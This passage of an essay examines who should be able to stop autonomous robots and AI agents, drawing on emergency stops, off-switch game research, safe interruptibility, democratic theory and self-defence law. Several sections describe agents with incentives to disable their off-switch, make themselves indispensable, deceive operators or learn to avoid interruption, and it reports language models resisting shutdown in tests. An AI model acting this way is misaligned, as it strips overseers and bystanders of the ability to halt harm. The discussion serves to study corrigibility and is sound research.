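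Airline pilots have a similar record with a stop that their rules require them to use. A plane that comes in to land too fast, too high or badly lined up is on an unstable approach, and the crew should abandon the landing, climb away and try again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that found crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The crews are highly trained, they know where the controls are, and their own lives are at risk. Presumably they expect to correct the approach before touching down, and most of the time they are right. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

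The comparison weakens the idea that missed stops come mainly from public ignorance. It is a little unfair to pilots, since an unstable approach usually ends in a normal landing, while a man strangling on an escalator needs someone to stop it. Still, a company that reserves the stop for its own remote operators should expect them to miss some, particularly if most of the alarms they see are harmless.

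Automatic shutdowns avoid these lapses, but the software that runs them can be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused the controllers to trigger an unnecessary shutdown, in which the plant lost some production.

### Fines, blame and delay

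Railways have threatened to punish misuse since the first passenger alarms. The 1933 handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Under Transport for London's current byelaws, anyone who stops an escalator when there is no emergency, or activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause", can be fined. Prosecutors can use the criminal law on endangering passengers against more serious misconduct.

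Penalties have not ended the misuse of train alarms. The train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, or about four a week. They caused over 4,100 minutes (about 68 hours) of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each. There might have been many more without the penalty, but the figures don't show whether that is so. They also leave out genuine alarms, which an operator would need to count to judge whether the handle is worth the delays. Saving even one life seems enough to justify that much delay in a year.

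Fines are hard to enforce when everyone present can press the button, because it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did. An open stop can also leave an injured rider with nobody to hold responsible, since the operator may not be liable either. Perez cites two American cases from 1997 in which courts declined to infer from an escalator accident alone that a department store had been negligent. A robot with cameras could record who pressed its button, which would make fines easier to enforce, but some people might then hesitate to press it when they should.

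A threatened fine can have that effect even without cameras. A commuter who sees a motionless man at the foot of an escalator at five in the morning may not be sure whether he is trapped or asleep. The words "without reasonable cause" protect people who make an honest mistake, but a warning sign displaying a large fine may not make that clear. The MBTA has tried encouragement instead. After the July accident, it praised the rider who had pressed the button and repeated that anyone could do the same, according to Elevator World's *Un incident sur les escaliers mécaniques du MBTA* (2026). An operator can combine the two approaches by telling people plainly that it will never penalise a mistake made in good faith, and fining only those who act out of malice, like the people who pulled Greater Anglia's alarms.

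Designers can also reduce the harm from a wrongful stop without judging anyone's motives. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches. An emergency stop acts at once and can throw riders off their feet. Using the glide stop for every halt would make pranks far less dangerous, but it could drag a trapped person another five feet into the machinery. This trade-off arises because escalators carry passengers. A small delivery robot has none, so it can stop abruptly from walking pace with little risk to anyone.

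## The off-switch game: what a press tells the agent, and whose press it is

An escalator's stop button works without any software deciding whether to stop. An autonomous agent's software, however, picks whichever action scores best against its goal, and a stopped agent scores nothing. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent may therefore have a reason to disable its stop button, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

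In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) found that such an agent would leave the button alone if it was unsure what a person wanted and could treat that person's press as good evidence. The result depends heavily on who is pressing, which makes it useful for thinking about presses by strangers.

### An agent that gains by waiting

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering a single action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a rough idea of them. The robot's sole aim is to get the best result for her. It moves first and has three choices:

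- It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only when U is positive, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her help, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off before it knows U, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is therefore:

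E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because choosing with knowledge of U is at least as good as choosing without it. Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −8:

| Robot's choice | If U is +10 | If U is −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting yields 4 more than acting on average, because half the time the human prevents a loss of 8. A robot that disabled its off-switch would lose that gain. If the robot already knew U, waiting would gain nothing.

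The press must also depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of its plans, waiting for the lightning would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a well-designed agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and prefers to eat it if nobody objects, but prefers to drop it when told. Similarly, a request to shut down can warn an agent of a danger it had thought very unlikely.

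Designers can't simply make a robot doubt everything, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easy to stop but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For example, a delivery robot would make few deliveries if it kept stopping to ask for approval.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever U is. Sometimes stopping a good action lowers the expected value of waiting by 5e, and sometimes allowing a bad one lowers it by another 4e, so waiting is worth 5 − 9e. Waiting still beats acting as long as e is below 4/9, or about 44%, so it can be better for the robot to wait even if the human is very unreliable.

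The agent can tolerate much less human error when it has good reason to be confident. If the chance of +10 were 90%, acting would be worth 8.2 and waiting 9 − 9.8e, so waiting would be better only if the human were wrong less than about 8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off-switch. The child in Perez's example, alone in a kitchen with an overheating oven, may be just as poor a judge of ovens, but should have the button because wrongly stopping an oven only spoils a meal.

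A single error rate doesn't distinguish missed stops from wrongful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that the robot needs only five numbers to choose correctly: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. In the example above, if the human wrongly stops a good action with probability f and misses a bad one with probability g, waiting is worth 5 − 5f − 4g. The robot should therefore wait for a nervous human who never misses a bad action, even if she also stops up to 80% of the good ones.

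People also tend to make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the human lets an action proceed at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. These frequent mistakes over small matters do little damage. The model fits a distracted owner fairly well, but not a prankster, who may enjoy stopping the most important delivery.

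Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, made the game more realistic by having the robot learn the human's preferences from her past choices, some of them mistaken. They proved that if she is fallible and the robot has no uncertainty about her preferences, waiting is never its best choice. In their simulation of 1,000 games with 30 noisy choices in each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never waited. An ordinary neural network makes that kind of estimate, so they recommend building agents that also track how wrong they might be.

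They also found that if each message burdens the human, an uncertain robot waits only when the expected gain outweighs that burden, and a certain robot acts without asking even a human who never errs. A delivery robot could not ask every pedestrian for permission. A public stop button avoids this burden by reversing the default, so that the robot carries on unless somebody presses the button. This works as well as waiting only if people press it before the harm is done.

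### A bystander at the button

The human in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth, which is rarely true of a bystander. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each player a different, partial view of the situation, though both still want the same result. A human can reason perfectly and still press at the wrong moment, as the firefighters at Lac-Mégantic did. A control system with information about the train's brakes would have had good reason not to treat their decision as proof that stopping was safe. If the human has no information that the agent lacks, the agent learns nothing by waiting for their decision.

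None of these papers works out the case of a stranger on the pavement, but the same reasoning extends to it. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a robot's next move will do harm with probability p. The harm would cost L, while a harmless move would gain B. A bystander presses the stop button with probability h if the move is harmful and m if it is not. After a press, the robot should compare two possibilities: a real danger that the bystander noticed, and a harmless move that she stopped anyway. Stopping is better when:

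p·h·L > (1 − p)·m·B

Let p = 0.01, L = 20, B = 1 and h = 0.6. The left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.99m, so the break-even value of m is about 0.12. The right response to a press then depends on the neighbourhood:

| | Few wrongful presses (m = 0.02) | Many wrongful presses (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a press signals real harm | 23% | 3% |
| Average result of carrying on after a press | −3.9 | +0.4 |
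| Better response | Stop | Carry on |

Most presses are wrongful in both neighbourhoods. Even in the first, more than three quarters are wrongful, but the robot should still stop every time, because the harm it occasionally avoids is much larger than the loss from missed deliveries. An operator might be right that most stops are unnecessary, but that alone would not justify removing the button.

With these figures, a press has to be about five times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. Someone like Carolyn Marvin, who stood in front of robots whenever she saw them, would be equally likely to press either way, so her press would be no evidence of danger. It could be evidence that she objects to delivery robots, but the formula has no term for her objection.

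Two presses may be enough when one is not. In the second neighbourhood, one press is only three times as likely when there is danger as when there is none, but two independent presses are nine times as likely. The presses are independent only if each person saw the problem for themselves. If three teenagers dare each other to press, their presses should count as one.

The formula also assumes that stopping does no harm. If a press might make a humanoid robot fall, the expected harm from the fall counts against stopping. In the first neighbourhood, that harm would have to reach 3.9 per stop before carrying on became the better choice.

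A quick restart has the opposite effect. So far, a wrongful stop has meant that the whole delivery is lost. Suppose instead that the owner can check the robot through its cameras and send it on its way, so that the loss is only a tenth as large. The break-even m then rises above 1, so the robot should stop for anyone. Much of the case against letting strangers stop a robot therefore depends on how long it takes to restart.

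### Whose loss counts

The calculation above adds up the bystander's injuries and the owner's income as though they belonged to one person. They do in the off-switch game, because the robot serves the human who holds the switch.

An agent that worked only for its owner would count an injury to a stranger only as far as it harmed the owner, perhaps through compensation or bad publicity. If the owner bears a tenth of the loss, L falls from 20 to 2 and the break-even m falls to about 0.012. The robot should then carry on even in the neighbourhood with few wrongful presses, ignoring a press it understood. So we can't decide from the mathematics alone whether strangers should be able to stop the robot, because the result depends on how much their losses should count, which is a moral question.

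The literature has little on off-switch games with several humans whose interests differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three authors as the signalling paper, proves that a human has no reason to lie to a robot that serves her. It predicts that deception will arise once more people are involved, but also leaves that case to future work. For example, a rival company's employee might stop a delivery robot by pretending to see a hazard.

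Their closest substitute is one person with two conflicting goals. If an action is better for one goal and worse for the other, she may be unable to rank it against the alternative. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days. She then looks unreliable to the robot, and a robot with no uncertainty stops deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that two options are not comparable.

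One could read the two goals as belonging to an owner and a passer-by. A delivery that pleases the customer but blocks a wheelchair user is better for one and worse for the other, so the model would leave the two options unranked. This reflects the conflict, but the robot still has to choose what to do.

### An off-switch or only advice

In the neighbourhood with many wrongful presses, the robot registers the press, does the calculation and drives on. It seems fair to object that pressing the button only gives the robot advice, so the button isn't an off-switch. A person about to be hit needs the robot to stop immediately, without first assessing how reliable presses are in that neighbourhood.

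The calculation is also likely to go wrong when a stop matters most, because the fault that makes an agent dangerous can distort its estimate of the danger. Suppose the robot believes that one move in a thousand is harmful when the true rate is one in a hundred. Its break-even m falls to about 0.012, and it ignores the reliable neighbourhood just as the selfish robot did. Several leading language models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad points out that clearer instructions removed much of the resistance.

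A press also matters less to an agent that can get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such an agent might disable its switch, gather that information and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on whether agents come to treat human override as a cost, concludes that deference depends on these other sources as well as on how accurately the agent judges its own uncertainty. Better cameras would make a delivery robot safer in most respects but would also give it less reason to defer to a passer-by.

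*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) defends robots that weigh their orders. A robot with a perfect model of what matters to a person can always do better by deciding when to obey than by obeying blindly. No real robot has a perfect model, however. The paper finds that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant factors. If a delivery robot's model covers speed and punctuality but not wheelchair access, a wheelchair user's press of the off switch will look like a mistake to the robot. The paper recommends giving robots more complex models, so that they err towards obedience.

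It also proposes a test for whether the robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. If the robot estimates those preferences by finding the ones that best explain the person's orders, it should nearly always obey the first order, since it has no others to weigh against it. If it calculates that it should disobey even that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should become more obedient. The researchers designed the test for a robot with one human. If the test also applied to strangers, it would favour obeying them, because a passer-by usually presses the switch only once.

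### Putting the stop above every task

A more direct answer to the objection is to make the agent obey a stop whatever else it could achieve. Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large bonus for complying can't guarantee this. If the bonus is 1,000 and each delivery is worth 1, a robot that could make 1,001 more deliveries by ignoring the stop would do better to ignore it. A designer can raise the bonus, but a long enough list of tasks will always be worth more. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the robot could no longer tell a good delivery from a bad one.

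Their solution is to keep two separate scores and compare them in order, as a dictionary does with letters. The first score records only whether the agent is doing as the shutdown command says. The second records how well it is doing its task, and it counts only between options that tie on the first. No number of deliveries can then outweigh a stop, yet the robot can still rank its deliveries. ("Non-Archimedean" in the paper's title means that some values are infinitely larger than others.)

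The first score has to depend on the current command. If the human has said stop, the agent scores 1 for stopping and 0 for continuing. If she hasn't, it scores 1 for continuing and 0 for shutting itself down. An agent that valued being off regardless of the command would try to get someone to press the button. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent could easily fail to learn this dependence from examples of human preferences, so they suggest that designers build it in.

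Absolute priority works better for a stop command than for most rules. A car that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never set off, since every journey carries some risk. A stop command is much clearer than that rule, and engineers can prepare for its effects. For example, a pilot can take over when someone shuts down an autopilot, while a machine without a pilot needs a safe state to go to.

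This answers the objection that the robot merely takes advice, but it leaves open whose command has priority. If everyone's does, the robot in the second neighbourhood stops for every prankster, and if only the owner's does, strangers can at most give advice. Under absolute priority, the designer still has to do the bystander calculation, once and in advance, which seems better to me than leaving it to the agent.

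A designer can use records from many streets and doesn't have to decide while the robot is rolling towards someone. Factory emergency stops already work this way.

Thorstad is more cautious about absolute rules. He defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the right response to a request may depend on them, just as the right response to smoke on a train depends on whether the train is in a tunnel or at a platform. He also warns that some ways of making agents easy to stop greatly reduce their performance. One method trains an agent to have no preference between a short run and a long one, so that it has no reason to resist being cut short. In a simple game, such an agent chooses at random between playing for two moves and playing for five, even when the longer game offers many more coins. A delivery robot built this way would not resist a bystander who tried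 to shut it down, but it might also pass up a chance to finish its round.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, approach the problem from the human's side, by asking what has to be true for a stop to protect the person who holds it. They give three conditions:

- The agent is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when the human asks, along with any other agents it has created.
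- The human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing looks worse than stopping. She may also ask when there is no need.
- The agent is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not, on average, leave her worse off than an agreed neutral level.

Together these guarantee that the agent does her no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the overall result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures is no worse than neutral.

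Caution stops an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ask it to shut down. An agent could do this without disobeying anyone, for example by becoming the only thing keeping a building's pipes from freezing. Vigilance rules out deception, because an agent that hid its plans could leave the human unaware that she ought to press the off switch.

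The proof doesn't require the agent to judge whether a press is wise, so it is a good reply to the complaint about advice. The guarantee is modest, though, because a human who pressed the button every time would count as perfectly vigilant even though her robot would never accomplish anything. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that vigilance may require constant supervision, which would defeat much of the purpose of an autonomous agent.

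These conditions hold only for a particular agent and a particular human. A delivery robot can be fully under its owner's control and still endanger the neighbours, because the owner may have no reason to press the off switch when only they are at risk. To protect the neighbours in the same way, the robot would have to obey them too, and they would have to notice the danger. The commuters at Davis station show how badly people can fail to notice it.

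### Learning without avoiding the button

Stopping an agent can also change how it behaves later. Many agents learn through reinforcement learning, which means they try different actions and repeat those that earn a reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to avoid the stop by staying in to sort boxes, although nobody wanted it to give up the more valuable job.

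A delivery robot that learned this way might abandon a street where pranksters kept stopping it, and everyone living there would lose their deliveries. It might also avoid a street where residents stopped it for good reasons, which would hide the fault they were responding to and leave it unfixed.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not, in the long run, stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether an agent qualifies can depend on a small detail of its learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and update it after every step. Q-learning bases the update on the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If a human forces the warehouse robot to shut down, Sarsa includes the forced shutdown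 in its estimate and lowers the expected reward for going outside, whereas Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by basing its update on an action the agent would have chosen for itself.

Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, which it can't do if people interrupt it constantly, so it ignores some presses at first and obeys more reliably over time. On one of their schedules, at its slowest setting, the agent would still ignore one press in ten after about 22,000 steps. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a public button when somebody's foot is under a wheel. They say they aim to make an agent interruptible only in ways its designers specify, not "by anyone at any time".

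The off-switch game and safe interruptibility differ on what a robot should learn from a press because they start from different assumptions. In the game, a press is evidence that the robot has misjudged what people want. A safely interruptible agent learns as though the press had never happened, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the right rewards. The rain in their example is not the robot's fault. On a pavement, some stops are like the rain, while others reveal a real fault, such as a habit of parking on wheelchair ramps. The robot could obey every stop immediately and leave its developer to decide afterwards which ones should change its behaviour.

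Safe interruptibility does not solve the problem of the agent that wants to fetch the coffee. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that it only changes what an agent learns after an interruption. An agent clever enough to foresee that being stopped would keep it from its goal could act to prevent the stop before anyone had ever pressed the button.

### Many agents and unreliable operators

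Agents can also learn from stops meant for other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and small penalties for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, since the time saved outweighs the small penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

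Adam could also brake maliciously, in a pattern that taught Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues want agents to learn properly even when an operator is "Byzantine", the computer science term for one who behaves as badly as possible. A prankster with access to a public stop button would be a fairly mild example.

Their standard requires that interruptions not prevent the agents from trying every action in every situation, and that what an agent learns from an experience not depend on how often people interrupt. Agents that can see what all the others are doing can meet this standard with a method such as Q-learning, because they can tell that Adam's car slowed down and allow for it. Agents that see only their own actions cannot, so Bob's car would treat a delay caused by Adam's braking as if the road had caused it.

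The remedy for these agents is to signal every agent in the group whenever anyone interrupts one of them, so that they all leave that moment out of their learning. A fleet of delivery robots that learned separately would need something similar. Otherwise, someone with a grudge could affect how the other robots drive by pressing one robot's button.

Discarding experiences is also risky. If people interrupt robots only at one junction, and the robots discard every experience of arriving there, the robots may learn that the junction can't be reached. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in their model, where an interruption depends on the situation before the agents move and not on what happens next. But bystanders often press the button because of what has just happened. If the robots discarded a near miss because somebody pressed the button during it, they would lose the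 experience they most needed to learn from.

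## Principals only, or anyone affected: the arguments

The mathematics of the off-switch can tell an agent how much weight to give a press once somebody has decided whose presses count. There are four main views about who should be able to stop an agent:

- **Principals only.** The owner, user or developer may stop the agent, and nobody else.
- **Anyone affected.** Everyone the agent puts at risk or otherwise affects may stop it too.
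- **Open stop.** Anyone at all may stop it, but only principals may redirect or restart it.
- **Alarm.** Bystanders may raise an alarm, and a trained person decides whether to stop the agent.

Four cases show the differences. In Perez's example, a child is alone in a kitchen while an agent lets a connected oven overheat. In the other three, which are invented, a stranger halts a robot taking medicine to a patient, a protester blocks a lawful delivery, and a man beating somebody up disables a nearby robot that is calling the police.

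| | Principals only | Anyone affected | Open stop | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child and oven | Oven stays on until a parent notices | Child can turn it off | Child can turn it off; a parent turns it back on | Child calls for help and waits |
| Stranger and medicine | Robot carries on | Robot stops if it affects the stranger | Robot stops until the owner restarts it | Robot carries on unless the operator agrees to stop |
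| Protester and delivery | Her press does nothing | Depends on whether lost jobs count | Robot stops until the owner restarts it | Operator hears her objection and sends the robot on |
| Attacker and call for help | Call continues | He can say that the call affects him | Robot stops, perhaps in mid-call | Call continues |

### Leaving the stop to those who answer for the agent

An owner may have to pay when a robot damages something or delivers late, so it seems fair that the owner should decide when it stops. A stranger who presses a button and walks away pays nothing. The owner also knows more about the task. A pharmacy, for example, knows that the parcel contains insulin and that the patient has run out, but a passerby can't tell this by looking at the robot.

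Robots that stop for everyone are also open to sabotage, since a company could hold up a rival's whole fleet by paying a few people to press buttons. Perez warns that a system obeying whoever plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted", and cites agents on a public messaging platform that carried out consequential tasks for strangers as readily as for their owners.

Safety guidance often takes the principals' control for granted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the power of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary, which a passer-by could hardly do. But this definition groups stopping an agent with much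 more dangerous powers. Reversing an agent's payments requires access to the owner's accounts, which is a good reason to deny strangers that power, but not a reason to prevent them from halting the next payment.

The oven is the worst case for this view, because the only person who can see the smoke has no permission to act. Defenders of the view can reply that the parents should have given the child permission, or that the oven should shut off automatically above a set temperature. Both are good ideas, and the automatic shut-off would protect even a sleeping child. But parents can only give permission to people they expect to be in the kitchen, so a neighbour's child or a plumber would still lack it.

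Principals may also have too little reason to stop an agent that endangers only other people. Making them pay for the harm would help, but an injured person first has to find out whose agent it was and prove what it did. A principals-only rule is also hard to enforce in public. Even if the robot's stop button doesn't work for the protester, she can stand in front of the robot, which will stop to avoid hitting her.

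### A say for everyone affected

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in any decision that affects their interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can't control. Fung and Gray, introducing a book on the principle, describe people whose interests a democracy profoundly affects but who have no way to influence it. A pedestrian is in a similar position when a delivery company decides what she will meet on the pavement, since she has no vote in that decision.

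It is hard to say who counts as affected. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the people a decision affects depend on which option wins, which depends on who votes, so nobody can identify the affected people first and then ask them to decide. He concluded that a principle of including those affected has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a government could mean almost everybody on earth. Critics have replied that a principle that lets everyone in is no use for settling who belongs in an electorate.

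Goodin's conclusion is much less awkward when applied to a stop button. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a delivery robot's way, so the button has to work for anyone the robot might meet, but only people near the robot can press it. An email agent can reach anyone with an address, but its designer can let each recipient stop only the messages sent to them.

The principle also excludes people. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that people have no valid claim to take part in a decision that does not significantly affect them. Read strictly, this would bar a passer-by from stopping a robot that is about to hit somebody else. The rider who pressed the button at Davis station in July, for example, was not the one caught in the escalator. Defenders would presumably let people act on behalf of others, but then almost anybody nearby could claim to be doing so.

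A bigger difficulty is that a say in a decision normally means a share of it, whereas a stop button lets one person make the whole decision. The patient waiting for medicine is also affected, but has no button to keep the robot going. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether a person's voting weight should be proportional to how much a decision affects them. If it were, the patient would easily outvote a stranger who found the robot annoying, but would lose to a stranger it was about to injure.

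Angell and Huseby also consider a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total amount of voting power, to spread over decisions as they choose. A designer could imitate this by allowing each passer-by a few presses of the stop button a month. That would restrain pranksters, but the robots would have to identify everyone who pressed, and somebody could use up their last press the day before a real emergency. Defenders of letting affected people stop a robot might do better to admit that this power is a veto, because nobody can hold a vote while a robot is rolling towards a wheelchair, and a delayed parcel usually does less harm than a broken leg.

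### Risks that nobody agreed to

The case for a veto is stronger when the agent imposes a physical risk. A pedestrian in a delivery robot's path, unlike the customer who ordered lunch, hasn't accepted any risk of a collision. But the company can't realistically ask every pedestrian for consent, and if it had to, a single refusal could close the street to robots, just as it could to cars if drivers needed the same consent.

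The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a middle position between ignoring consent and requiring it from everyone. He starts from the presumption that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. That right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but many pedestrians also drive, and nearly all of them eat food delivered by lorry. Delivery robots pass this test less clearly, because someone who never orders from them but has to step around them every day gets little in return.

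A stop button could make the exchange fairer by letting the pedestrian withdraw from a risk when she meets it, without the company having to find her and ask beforehand. It is an imperfect substitute for consent, because she has to notice the danger in time. This argument also doesn't justify letting her stop an agent that puts her at no risk.

The protester, Carolyn Marvin, objects to the loss of delivery jobs but does not have one herself. A strict version of the affected person's stop would therefore let a courier halt the robot but not her, which seems arbitrary when both have the same complaint. If lost income counts as being affected, the attacker can also correctly argue that a call to the police affects him. Defenders can avoid both results by counting only certain interests, such as bodily safety and being able to use the pavement. This would limit the stop to people at risk, which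 is narrower than the all-affected principle but easier to apply.

The protester's complaint would still be unanswered. A reasonable reply is that she should have her say when the city decides whether to allow delivery robots at all, since couriers, customers and disabled residents can take part in that decision too. That reply is convincing only if the city gives these people a chance to take part.

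### Do affected people decide better?

Bystanders also often see a danger first. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the related question of whether experts or the people affected should decide what an AI system may do. They separate arguments about legitimacy from arguments about results. One argument about results is that people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that defenders of the argument need to show that experts would do worse.

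Another argument for letting anyone affected intervene uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet these conditions. Even if they did, the theorem would not support a stop button, because one mistaken person can press it while a hundred others see nothing wrong. The better argument is that a pedestrian can see that a robot's wheel is about to go over a kerb when its owner is five miles away and can't see it.

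Records of past harm suggest that missed stops are common. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. This doesn't show that missed stops outnumber wrongful ones, because such a database will tend to leave out both agents that somebody stopped in time and harm from wrongful stops, such as medicine that arrived late because someone stopped an agent as a prank.

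His other finding, which is more useful here, is that where somebody could in principle have stopped the system, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted autonomously, the means to stop them were mostly missing. Telling pedestrians that they have a right to stop a robot will therefore achieve little unless the robot also has a stop button.

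### Stopping a robot by force

People who have no access to a robot's stop control may still have a legal right to use force against it. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, examined when American law permits this, including how hard someone may shove an office robot that rolls over their foot. Summarising a draft of the paper in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*, they argued that the ordinary rules should apply, so that a person who reasonably fears harm may respond in proportion to it. Because courts treat a robot as property and value life far above property, someone who fears injury may use force against a robot that would be unreasonable against a human attacker.

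Philosophers have long argued about whether a person may kill an attacker who is not to blame, such as someone who was secretly drugged. The question is simpler for a robot, which isn't to blame either but has no right to life. If a person breaks it, the only claim against them is the owner's, for damage to property.

When a robot threatens only property, Froomkin and Colangelo rely largely on a cost-benefit test. The defender should not do more damage than the threatened property is worth, with some allowance for a hasty decision made on poor information. A drone that merely crosses somebody's land does so little harm that shooting it down is never justified in a city, where the shot or the wreckage could hit a neighbour. In *Robot Law*, an interview with GE, Froomkin pointed out that, as a result, the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it. He and Colangelo worry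 that manufacturers will make robots look expensive to protect them.

Froomkin and Colangelo would allow more force in defence of privacy, because the victim can't know what a camera has recorded or what its owner will do with the pictures, and the drone will be gone before a court can act. Other lawyers and at least one judge are stricter. The law professor Ryan Calo said in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that to justify shooting one down, a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, someone else or perhaps their property. In California, a man had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, and a small-claims court found this unreasonable whether or not the drone was over the man's land. Froomkin and Colangelo think location should matter.

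Much of the trouble comes from people not knowing what a robot can do. Froomkin and Colangelo therefore propose banning armed robots in the United States and requiring mobile robots to carry lights, a registered identification number and markings that show whether they have a camera. Attacking a robot truthfully marked as harmless would be harder to justify. False markings would count as fraud or worse, since even a few could make people distrust all markings.

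In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) applied these rules to ground robots, which come much closer to people than drones do. They focused on people who neither use robots nor know much about them. In American law, self-defence generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a response in proportion to the threat. The belief can be mistaken, so a person who smashes a harmless robot may be within their rights if its behaviour would have frightened a reasonable person in the same situation.

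Zhu and colleagues show how a well-designed robot could cause that fear. In one of their examples, a robot keeps a polite distance behind somebody walking home alone at night, then speeds up to pass. In another, a legged robot bumps into a person at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers chose sitting as its safe mode, but a startled stranger may have no idea what it will do next.

People have widely understood gestures to show that they are withdrawing from a fight. In *Rowe v. United States*, which Zhu and colleagues cite, a man who had kicked another regained his right of self-defence by stepping back. Robots have no equivalent, and copying human behaviour may not provide one. In one experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when the person approached slowly. They therefore call for research into signals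 that people reliably understand, including how reactions differ between groups, and for standards that cover strangers as well as users. They also want companies to state publicly that a person's safety matters more than the robot in a physical conflict, even if the robot is destroyed.

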